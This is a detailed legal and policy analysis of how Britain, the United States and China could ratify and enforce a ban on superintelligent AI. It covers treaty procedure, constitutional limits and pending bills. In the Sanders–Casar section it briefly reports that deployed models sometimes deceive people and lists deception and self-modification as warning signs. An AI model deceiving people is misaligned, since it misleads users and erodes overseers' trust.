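The Commons listed the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for 19 November as the Commons chamber's first on the subject. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for limits on "runaway machine intelligence" and binding rules for the most powerful systems, but a debate of this kind cannot change the law.

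Burnham's position had shifted by 30 November. In its letter, the AI Security Institute warned, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham told the committee that humans must remain in control and proposed four principles for the G20, none of which is a ban: control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. In Byrne's transcript, the prime minister describes these as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

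Sobel's separate "kill switch" amendment on data centres may have better prospects, because it would be part of the government's own cyber security bill and so would not depend on the limited time for individual MPs' bills. It is also closer to the narrow security measures that the government has not ruled out. ControlAI reports that more than ten MPs from several parties support the amendment, and Sobel has urged the House of Lords to take it up.

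## How would the United States adopt and enforce a ban?

An American president can sign a treaty banning ASI, but needs the Senate's approval to ratify it, and Congress must pass a statute before anyone can be imprisoned for breaking it. The president often faces a Congress controlled by the other party, whereas a British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and could normally pass the law needed to carry out a treaty it wanted.

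### Three ways to join an agreement

| Route | Approval needed | What it can change in domestic law | What happens if a later president leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Self-executing clauses can override earlier statutes, but crimes and budgets need a new statute | Any implementing statute stays in force |
| Congressional–executive agreement | A majority in both houses and the president's signature | The approving statute can also create crimes, inspectors and a budget | The statute stays in force |
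| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | It cannot override a federal statute or create a crime | Little or nothing remains |

If all hundred senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although the United States had been the first country to sign it.

A congressional–executive agreement needs fewer senators than a treaty, though usually 60 must agree to end debate before a vote. Congress often approves trade deals this way, and it did the same for a 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union that froze the number of missile launchers. For an ASI ban, Congress could approve the agreement and pass the criminal law in one statute. Some senators would object that a commitment this important belongs in a treaty. A 1961 arms-control statute bars the president from agreeing to limit American armaments in a militarily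 significant way without either a treaty or an act of Congress, and a cap on military data centres might count as such a limit.

An agreement made by the president alone would be quickest but would have the least effect on companies. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* that a president cannot turn a treaty obligation that is not self-executing into domestic law, because that is Congress's job. By the same reasoning, a president who agreed with China to cap training runs could not make the cap binding on OpenAI with a memorandum.

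The president's lawyers could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let President Carter's deal to free American hostages end lawsuits against Iran. But the Court ruled that way partly because Congress had long accepted presidents settling claims against foreign countries. Presidents have no comparable history of closing down a domestic industry by agreement with a rival country.

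All three kinds of agreement are fairly easy for a president to leave. Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by members of Congress without deciding whether he had needed the Senate's consent. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In 2023 Congress forbade the president to leave NATO without the consent of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. A similar clause would make an AI treaty harder to leave, but a president might ignore it. The first Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required.

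A domestic ban would remain law even if the United States withdrew from the treaty, because only Congress can repeal a statute. However, a president can decline to enforce it. A law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app took effect in January 2025, and President Trump repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce it while he sought a deal. Congress could reduce this risk by letting state attorneys general sue companies that break the ban.

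### Does Congress have the power to pass the law?

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, but its power to regulate commerce between the states covers most of an AI ban. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress use that power to ban even home-grown marijuana. Companies that buy chips and sell AI services nationwide would have little chance of showing that they fall outside it.

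A treaty could fill any remaining gap in Congress's powers, such as over unpaid research on a privately owned computer. In the 1910s, lower courts struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds as beyond Congress's powers. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri challenged the new law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) because it implemented a valid treaty.

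*Bond v. United States* (2014) did not overrule that decision, but it shows how a prosecution under a treaty-implementing statute can fail. Carol Anne Bond spread toxic chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she received a six-year sentence. All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six concluded that the statute did not cover an ordinary local assault, because Congress had not clearly said that it did. The other three thought the statute did cover Bond's conduct, but that applying it to her was unconstitutional.

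Building ASI is much closer to the core concerns of a weapons treaty than Bond's crime was. But a statute that copied the MIRI draft's ban on work that would "materially advance toward" ASI could, on its face, cover a student's homework on making neural networks more efficient. After *Bond*, a court would probably read that phrase narrowly, but prosecutors would learn how narrowly only after charging someone, so Congress would do better to list the forbidden work.

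### What happened to the chemical weapons treaty

President Clinton sent the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Senate in November 1993. Its supporters called off a vote in September 1996 because they expected to lose. The Senate approved the treaty 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it entered into force.

The Senate attached 28 conditions. It removed five more in separate votes, including one that would have made the United States wait for Russia to ratify. Congress wrote some of the conditions into the 1998 implementing act and added limits of its own. An AI treaty would probably inherit several of these restrictions:

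| Rule for chemical weapons | Probable effect of the same rule on the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| The president must submit treaty amendments to the Senate | The American member of the Executive Council could not accept an amendment without two thirds of the Senate |
| If the owner objects to a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant | A foreign accusation would have to persuade an American judge |
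| The president may refuse an inspection that may threaten national security | The president could exclude inspectors from any AI company that works for the military |
| Inspectors may not send samples abroad for analysis | Code and training logs would have to stay in the country |
| Owners can sue the United States if an inspector's actions take their property | Taxpayers could have to pay for a stolen AI model |

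The president's power to refuse inspections is the most damaging of these, because the convention does not give any country that right. If a president used it to block a challenge inspection, the refusal would be legal under US law but would violate the treaty. No president has yet had to decide whether to do so. The same power would add little under the MIRI draft, which would already give the United States a veto, but it would matter much more under the book's version, in which a majority could order an inspection.

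The rule on samples could disrupt the checks on declared data centres. If it barred code from leaving the United States, the trusted facility where inspectors rerun an operator's jobs would have to be there, and China would presumably demand an equivalent facility of its own.

The treaty's supporters could fairly argue that the conditions were needed to win 74 votes. Outside the convention, the United States would have accepted no inspections at all. But other countries can copy each exception, and US officials would be very worried if China claimed the same power to refuse inspections that the president has.

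The United States was also late to implement the treaty in its own law. The Commerce Department did not issue its main regulations for the chemical industry until December 1999, and inspections of American chemical companies began in 2000, three years after ratification.

### Could the government forbid people to publish research?

Neither a treaty nor a statute can override the Constitution. The Supreme Court confirmed this for international agreements in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), when it held that an agreement with Britain could not justify trying an American civilian before a military court. The restriction on research is the part of an AI ban most likely to be found unconstitutional, because the First Amendment protects scientific writing.

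Training a model is mainly conduct, which the government can regulate even when it involves writing code, but publishing a paper about training is speech. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which requires the law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Courts are even more hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops publication in advance.

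Computer code falls between these categories. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government classed it as a weapon and required an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so other courts may find the opinion persuasive but don't have to follow it.

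In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government could regulate what the program did. A court could treat a file of model parameters the same way, since people download the file to run it and cannot read it.

The nuclear precedent is more helpful to the government but weaker than it looks. The Atomic Energy Act automatically makes nuclear weapons information secret under what is called the "born secret" rule. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an explanation of the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had worked out without access to classified documents. A federal judge temporarily stopped publication, writing that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Six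 months later a newspaper published similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article. No higher court ever ruled on the "born secret" rule.

The government's best argument for restricting AI research starts from that judge's reasoning. If a published method would let many people build something that could kill everyone, punishing the author afterwards wouldn't prevent the harm. Congress could limit the restriction to detailed instructions for a short list of dangerous methods and guarantee a fast hearing before a judge. The Supreme Court does sometimes accept limits on speech to protect national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it let Congress ban expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even advice about peaceful activities.

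A researcher's lawyer would answer that nobody can show which paper leads to ASI. A hydrogen bomb is a known device, but most efficiency research is useful for ordinary software, and its role in any catastrophe is speculative. *Holder* also covered only advice given in coordination with terrorist groups, and the Court noted that people remained free to speak independently.

The researcher's argument seems stronger against a rule as broad as the MIRI draft's ban on teaching and publishing prohibited research. A narrow rule on specific methods might survive. The government could much more easily refuse to fund the work. In 2014 it paused federal funding for certain experiments that could make viruses such as influenza more dangerous, but did not restrict privately funded research.

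### Would inspectors need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner refuses entry. But they can get an administrative warrant by showing only that the site fits a reasonable inspection plan. Routine visits to declared data centres could work the same way.

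The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it counted only four: alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. The government would argue that frontier AI is more dangerous than car scrapyards and that a company could delete its records while officials sought a warrant. A company would reply that Congress could then authorise warrantless searches of almost any business by first regulating it heavily. Congress could avoid most of this dispute by licensing large data centres and making inspection a condition of the licence, as it does for nuclear power plants.

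Undeclared sites are harder to inspect, mainly because of the evidence needed for a warrant. Judges can issue warrants within hours, so the 24-hour deadline in the MIRI draft is manageable. But if China accused an American company based on what a Chinese spy had seen, it might refuse to reveal its source, and a bare accusation would not give a judge probable cause for a criminal warrant. The Senate required that standard for every chemical weapons challenge inspection that the owner resists. An AI statute could instead use administrative warrants for industrial buildings and reserve criminal warrants for homes and for searches meant to gather evidence for a prosecution.

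### Would owners get compensation for their chips?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a program that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. If federal agents seized chips for a public project, the owners would have a strong claim to compensation. At 2025 prices, a million H100 chips would cost about $31 billion.

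The government can sometimes restrict how people use their property without compensating them. Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, which made Peter Mugler's brewery nearly worthless, and in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing. By that reasoning, the government could forbid large training runs without compensating companies for lost profits. It is less clear whether it would owe compensation for requiring owners to move their chips to a monitored building, though they would keep the chips and could still use them remotely.

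Destroying the chips would be the most disputed step. The government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to make landowners cut down cedar trees carrying a disease that threatened apple orchards, without compensating them for the trees. Owners would answer that the cedars were spreading the disease, while a chip is harmless until somebody misuses it. Congress could instead offer to compensate owners, which would be expensive but would give them a reason to declare chips they might otherwise hide.

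### Can a foreign body change American limits?

*NRDC v. EPA* (2006) suggests that if a treaty body lowered the compute limits, American courts would not automatically enforce the new ones. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to let the United States keep using some of it. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed more than the parties' decision permitted.

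The appeals court in Washington held that decisions made after ratification were international commitments, not law that a federal court could enforce. The judges reasoned that enforcing them would let an international body make American law without Congress or the president, which would raise serious constitutional problems. So if the MIRI draft's Council halved the training limit, an American company could keep using the old limit until the federal government changed it.

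Automatic enforcement of the Council's limits would let the president and China together change an American criminal law without a vote in Congress. Supporters of the treaty would point out that the United States can veto any limit it opposes, but the president's representative, rather than Congress, controls that veto.

Congress could solve most of this by authorising an American official to adopt new limits by regulation, much as it has for drugs. The attorney general can temporarily ban a new substance to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, and anyone who then sells it commits a crime. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), partly because Congress had specified what the attorney general must consider first. An AI statute written the same way could bring a thirty-day emergency limit into American law within days.

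### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar have proposed a statute that would permanently ban ASI without waiting for a treaty. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the text released in September defines ASI partly as a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. This definition is narrower than the one in the sponsors' earlier summary, which also covered systems that only match human performance.

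The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which its section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Ten thousand H100 chips could perform that many in about twelve days at peak speed. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

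Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A board of experts would advise the department.

Because the end of the pause is tied to staffing, a president who disliked the law would have to staff the department quickly to let companies resume work, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. The Department of Homeland Security began operating a little over three months after its statute was enacted, but it was formed mostly by combining existing agencies. No comparable collection of AI agencies exists, so the pause could last a year or more. A deadline, or a vote in Congress to extend the pause, would be a better way to control its length.

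The rules on warning signs are also unclear. Casar described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification as only a sign for the department to watch for. The difference matters because models already on sale sometimes deceive people. If the bill bans every system that can do so, it could remove most chatbots from the market, although Casar said it would not pause all AI.

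Individuals who violate the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders and Casar compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme does carry up to 20 years, but making an atomic bomb without authority carries at least 25 years.

Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. Most American companies get their charters from a state such as Delaware, but federal law already has similar penalties. Courts can dissolve businesses involved in organised crime, and regulators can cancel a national bank's charter after a conviction for money laundering. Dissolution would frighten investors far more than a fine. But a dangerous model could survive it, because a dissolved company's assets normally go to its creditors and shareholders. The bill partly deals with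 this by having the department supervise the destruction of any ASI.

The ban applies to any "person or entity". American courts usually presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government, so the Pentagon might argue that it could still build ASI. "Entity" may be broad enough to cover federal agencies, but naming them would remove the doubt, and a treaty would also have to bind them.

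### Would the bill carry out a treaty?

The bill would make it national policy to seek international agreements, and the new department would work on them with the State Department. This could encourage a willing president to act but would do little to move an unwilling one, since Congress cannot negotiate treaties itself and presidents often treat such instructions as advice. The day before the bill's release, Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

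If the United States later joined the MIRI draft, Congress would have to tighten the statute. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would fall below the bill's threshold for advanced AI but would be five times the treaty's limit. The department could also charter runs that the treaty bans. The published descriptions of the bill mention neither a duty to move chips into monitored buildings nor a right of entry for foreign inspectors. An earlier Sanders bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee in March, would crudely limit hardware by stopping construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on the dangers of AI.

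Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their worry is reasonable, given MIRI's estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A longer pause could end the American lead and take away some American influence over any treaty. Supporters can reply that a country with a ban already in force makes a more believable offer, because China would not have to wonder whether Congress would enact the ban after ratification.

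The bill had no number when its sponsors announced it on 23 September, and Cappelletti wrote that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking personally, endorsed it. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants stronger rules, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

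Any bill that has not become law lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That improves a reintroduced bill's chances of a hearing, but overriding a veto would take two thirds of both houses.

### The rival proposals

Hashim and colleagues identify three other serious bills on frontier AI as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. None would ban superintelligence or override stronger state laws.

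| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding standards and tests before internal use or release |
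| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with Trahan among its backers. It combined audits and incident reports with uniform national standards meant to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

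Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Because it requires approval before release, it would offer less protection against a system that becomes dangerous while its developer is still using it privately. The SAFE AI Act also covers this period of private use.

The SAFE AI Act is also the closest of the three to a law that could implement a treaty. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to frontier models, including compute. The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. However, in the passage they quote, companies specify the limits, so it is unclear whether the center could impose the limits set by a treaty, though Congress could clarify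 this by adding a sentence to the bill.

Maloy is a Republican, which makes the SAFE AI Act the only one of the three with backers from both parties. But it is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold if efficiency improved threefold a year, or about fifteenfold if it improved sixfold. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt work almost immediately, and these powers make the delay less dangerous if the secretary is willing to use them.

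### What a president could do without a new law

Existing statutes already cover much of what a treaty would require at the border, but very little of what it would require at home.

| Treaty duty | Existing power | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips and chip-making machines from outsiders | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Smuggling |
| Stop Americans helping foreign ASI projects | The same act, and emergency sanctions | The act covers only certain kinds of foreign work |
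| Make companies report chips and training runs | Defense Production Act | No general right to inspect |
| Stop the government's own ASI projects | The president's control of federal agencies | A later president can reverse the order |
| Ban large training runs by private companies | None that is clear | Needs a statute |
| Move private chips and admit foreign inspectors | None, unless owners consent | Needs a statute |

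Export controls are the most useful of these powers, though they do not stop an American company from training a model in the United States for its own use. The Commerce Department can require licences for chips, chip-making equipment and some foreign products made with American technology. In October 2022 it also began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule requiring licences to export the parameters of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. Wilful violations of the 2018 act can bring up to 20 years in prison.

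The president can also declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president could use this power to sanction a country that broke the treaty. But the threat must come largely from abroad, and the act exempts most published information. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, so the justices seem unlikely to rule that it lets the president close American AI laboratories.

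President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that Congress must periodically renew, requiring developers to report large computing clusters and training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. A future president could try to restore it with a threshold of 10^22, the level at which the MIRI draft starts requiring approval, so that much of the treaty's reporting system would be in place before ratification. The act also lets the president direct scarce materials towards national defence, but using it to forbid an entire field of research would be legally doubtful.

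*Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) limits a president's power to order data centres to close without authorisation from Congress. President Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Informal pressure can still achieve a lot while companies cooperate. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, and report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

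## How would China adopt and enforce a ban?

China's leaders could turn an ASI ban into national law much faster than an American president could, because no opposition party, independent court or state government can block a decision of the Communist Party. Other countries would have more trouble confirming that China was enforcing the ban, especially against its own army.

### Who decides?

The Communist Party would decide on a ban first. Article 5 of *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which Xinhua published in English, puts foreign relations under the Party's "centralized and overall leadership". Before concluding a treaty that involves vital national interests, officials must also report it to the Party's Central Committee. The State Council, China's cabinet, has required this since January 2023, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations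 on concluding treaties* (2022). A treaty banning ASI would involve such interests.

The State Council then runs the negotiations. *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), a statute published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out the steps. The foreign ministry, alone or with the ministry responsible for the subject, drafts China's proposed treaty, and the State Council must approve it. Negotiators need new approval for major changes. After the treaty is signed, the State Council sends it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), a body of about 170 people that passes most laws between the Congress's annual sessions. If the Standing Committee votes to ratify, the president carries out its decision.

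The 1990 law requires this vote for political treaties, for treaties that conflict with Chinese law, and for any treaty whose parties agree that it needs ratification. An ASI ban would probably meet all three conditions. But Cai (2017), in *Chinese Foreign Relations Law*, notes that the State Council has approved many tax and investment agreements without a vote, although they were important enough to need one. It could probably also approve a modest AI deal by itself, such as the channel for AI incidents that China and the United States have discussed.

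China can ratify treaties quickly. The Standing Committee approved a convention creating an international mediation organisation on 27 June 2025, four weeks after China signed it (NPC Observer, 2025). However, China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998, and has ratified neither. A Chinese signature on an ASI ban would therefore be weak evidence that China would ratify it.

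Under the 1990 law, a treaty between two countries with different domestic procedures takes effect only after each has completed its own and notified the other. China could ratify a treaty with the United States within weeks and still have no obligations under it until the US Senate had voted. The law also requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it. On paper, a Chinese president therefore has less freedom to withdraw than an American one, although in practice the Party leadership controls both joining and leaving.

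Chinese law makes the Chinese and foreign-language texts of a bilateral treaty equally authoritative. This could cause trouble over definitions, since the American announcement of September 2026 used "super intelligence" where the Chinese one used "AI". The parties can agree that a text in a third language prevails if the two differ, but matching the definitions before signing would be safer.

### Why ratification would not be enough

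China's Constitution does not specify whether a ratified treaty becomes part of national law, and the government has given inconsistent answers. In 1990, Chinese delegates told the UN Committee against Torture that a treaty bound China as soon as it entered into force, without special laws (Ahl 2011, *Statements of the Chinese Government before Human Rights Treaty Bodies*). Other official statements said that specific measures were necessary. Ahl found that Chinese courts did not apply human rights treaties directly, and that these treaties took effect only through new legislation.

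In December 2023, the Supreme People's Court reaffirmed that treaties prevail over domestic law in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, according to China Justice Observer (2024). That rule could help a company in a contract dispute, but it would not let a prosecutor charge anyone with training a banned model. China's Criminal Law allows punishment only for conduct that a statute defines as a crime, and only the NPC or its Standing Committee can pass such a statute. The State Council can issue regulations that ban an activity and set fines, but it cannot create prison sentences.

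China can carry out some UN Security Council decisions faster. Under Article 35 of the 2023 law, the foreign ministry publishes binding sanctions resolutions, and everyone in China must then comply. If the Security Council imposed sanctions on a country that was building ASI, Chinese companies would have to stop supplying it, even without a new statute.

Article 31 of the same law could weaken a ban, because it forbids carrying out treaties in ways that undermine China's sovereignty, national security or public interests. Rudolf (2023), in *China's Foreign Relations Law*, calls this the law's most concerning provision, since officials could interpret such vague words broadly and change their interpretation over time. One obvious use would be to refuse an inspection of an AI company that works for the army. The United States has given its president a similar power to refuse chemical weapons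 inspections, so American negotiators would find it hard to object in principle.

Under Article 30 of the 2023 Law on Foreign Relations, treaties must not contravene the Constitution. Mo argues in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* that the law has reinvigorated constitutional review. But the Standing Committee oversees that review, so it would be judging an ASI treaty that it had itself ratified. China's Constitution protects scientific research, but Ahl notes that people generally cannot rely on constitutional rights in court. A Chinese scientist would therefore be much less likely than an American one to overturn a ban on publishing research.

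### Two precedents

China began carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention before the treaty bound it. In December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved ratification, the State Council issued regulations that divided dangerous chemicals into four classes and required permission to make the most dangerous ones. A company that made controlled chemicals illegally and ignored an order to stop faced a fine of up to 200,000 yuan, less than $30,000 today. The Standing Committee did not add a specific crime of making or trading in poisonous substances until December 2001, after the September 11 attacks in the United States. That crime can carry the death penalty in serious cases.

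The regulations let a ministry update the list of chemicals with the State Council's approval. The convention's new controls on nerve agents took effect in June 2020, and China published a revised list that month. Five years later, many other parties had still not reported the change. China could use the same method to adopt new limits on training runs, including the MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency limits. But if it copied the rest of the chemical precedent, the heaviest penalty an AI company faced might, for years, be a small fine.

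After He Jiankui's experiment on human embryos, China took about two years to make it a crime to implant gene-edited or cloned ones. The Standing Committee amended the Criminal Law in December 2020, and the change took effect the following March. Offenders can receive up to seven years in prison if the circumstances are especially serious. The crime does not cover laboratory research on edited embryos. A Chinese ASI law could similarly punish unauthorised training runs, but it would need further rules for research that makes large runs unnecessary.

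The Standing Committee can act much faster in an emergency. In February 2020, a month after the lockdown of Wuhan began, it issued a single decision that banned people from eating wild land animals or trading them for food. The new criminal penalties followed in the amendment that December. An AI ban could follow the same sequence, which would let China meet the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for moving chips even if the criminal law took longer.

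### What existing rules could do

China already regulates AI heavily, but mostly as a service to the public or as an export.

| Existing instrument | Use in an ASI ban | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Security assessments of public services such as chatbots | They exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public |
| Algorithm filing (2022) | A register of some companies' systems | It does not limit training |
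| Data-centre approvals | Power to delay or refuse large sites | They do not control what the chips compute |
| Export Control Law (2020) | Restrictions on chips, models and technical help for foreigners | It does not stop development in China |

The exemption for private systems is the most serious gap, because a company could train an ASI for its own use without triggering the generative AI rules. Data-centre approvals give officials more control over training, since a large site needs an energy review and a power supply. Officials have already used their influence over hardware by telling state-funded data centres in the early stages of construction to remove foreign AI chips, Reuters reported in November 2025.

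The Export Control Law expressly covers items that China must control to meet its international obligations, so China could carry out a treaty's trade rules with few changes to the law. The government can also control unlisted items for up to two years. This would let China stop sales of a newly restricted chip to countries outside the treaty while officials prepared a permanent rule.

China has no general AI law that would fill the gaps in its domestic rules. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, includes an article on AI, but it mainly sets broad aims such as better risk monitoring. According to NPC Observer, the full NPC passed three laws at its 2026 session, on ethnic unity, the environment and the procedure for five-year plans, and none was about AI. In 2023, scholars led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model AI law that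 would require a licence to develop or provide AI on a "negative list". Such a list could include training runs above a treaty's limit, and the licence requirement would apply before release.

### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue of export restrictions, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information systems or core government work. Exporting designs for some advanced AI chips would require permission. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

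The controls cover running restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners' access to those models through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A customer in Brazil could therefore keep using a Chinese model over the internet, but the developer might need permission to install it in a Brazilian data centre.

These rules would not prevent anyone from building ASI in China. They do require officials to sort models by sensitivity, a skill that a licensing system would need. But they could obstruct a treaty. The MIRI draft requires governments to give its technical body the training code for many runs, and sending that code abroad might count as a prohibited export. China would have to make an exception for treaty inspectors, and to drop the exemption for published work if the treaty banned publishing certain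 methods.

Companies responded to the new policy almost immediately. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that the AI developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. This is good evidence that leading companies pay attention to Beijing, but registering requires little sacrifice, and an order to abandon their best models would test their obedience far more.

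### Hong Kong and Macao

A treaty that China ratifies does not always apply in Hong Kong and Macao, which have their own legal systems. The Chinese foreign ministry's *2014年中国参加的多边公约一览表* (2015) lists a North Pacific fisheries convention that China ratified in 2014 but had not yet applied to either territory. A similar gap in an ASI ban could let a mainland company move its training to a data centre in Hong Kong.

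The State Council could ensure that an ASI ban covers Hong Kong and Macau. Under its 2022 rules, it normally asks their governments for comments on a multilateral treaty. If the treaty concerns diplomacy or defence, or by its nature must apply to the whole country, the State Council only notifies them that it will apply, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022). An ASI ban would fit this exception, and its text could remove any doubt by requiring parties to apply it throughout their territory.

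Hong Kong would still need its own statute because, as the Hong Kong government lawyer 曾 (2019) explains in *香港特區對外締結和適用條約新情况*, the territory has a dualist system. It passed its chemical weapons ordinance only in 2003, six years after the convention entered into force. Macao inherited Portuguese legal traditions, and its Civil Code ranks applicable treaties above ordinary laws, but it too would need a statute to create a crime and set a sentence.

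### Would officials enforce the ban?

*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's 2024 plan for a twenty-year pause, calls for each country to have an AI regulator that is independent of politicians and can stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies. This design does not suit China, where the Party controls regulators, courts and the legislature. China set up a separate electricity regulator in 2003, but other officials kept control of prices, and the government merged the regulator into the energy administration ten years later. If the Party wanted a Chinese company to lead the world in AI, a regulator under Party control would struggle to stop that company.

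China's civilian nuclear industry is a more realistic model. Its safety regulator is part of a government ministry but has a good reputation for technical competence, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects some facilities. An AI treaty could require qualified staff, published rules and outside checks without requiring a regulator independent of the Party.

Local governments are another weak point in enforcement, because they carry out many national policies and their leaders have reason to protect companies that bring investment and prestige. The speech-recognition company iFlytek is important to Anhui province, and Guizhou has built much of its growth plan around data centres. Officials there might warn a company before an inspection or delay closing its site.

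Local officials undermined China's efforts to reduce air pollution. After Beijing announced a national clean-up plan in 2013, officials in industrial provinces such as Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions to protect local factories. In Xi'an, environmental officials stuffed cotton yarn into air monitors to improve the readings, and a court jailed them in 2017. The central government responded by sending its own inspection teams. Average levels of fine particles in Beijing's air fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017, so central pressure worked, but it took years.

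Companies may also break rules without anyone inside objecting. In 2023, security researchers found that versions of the shopping app Pinduoduo exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data. A company willing to do that for advertising might also hide a training run if it were worth far more. Party committees inside companies could help detect hidden runs, though their members would report to the Party, not to a treaty body.

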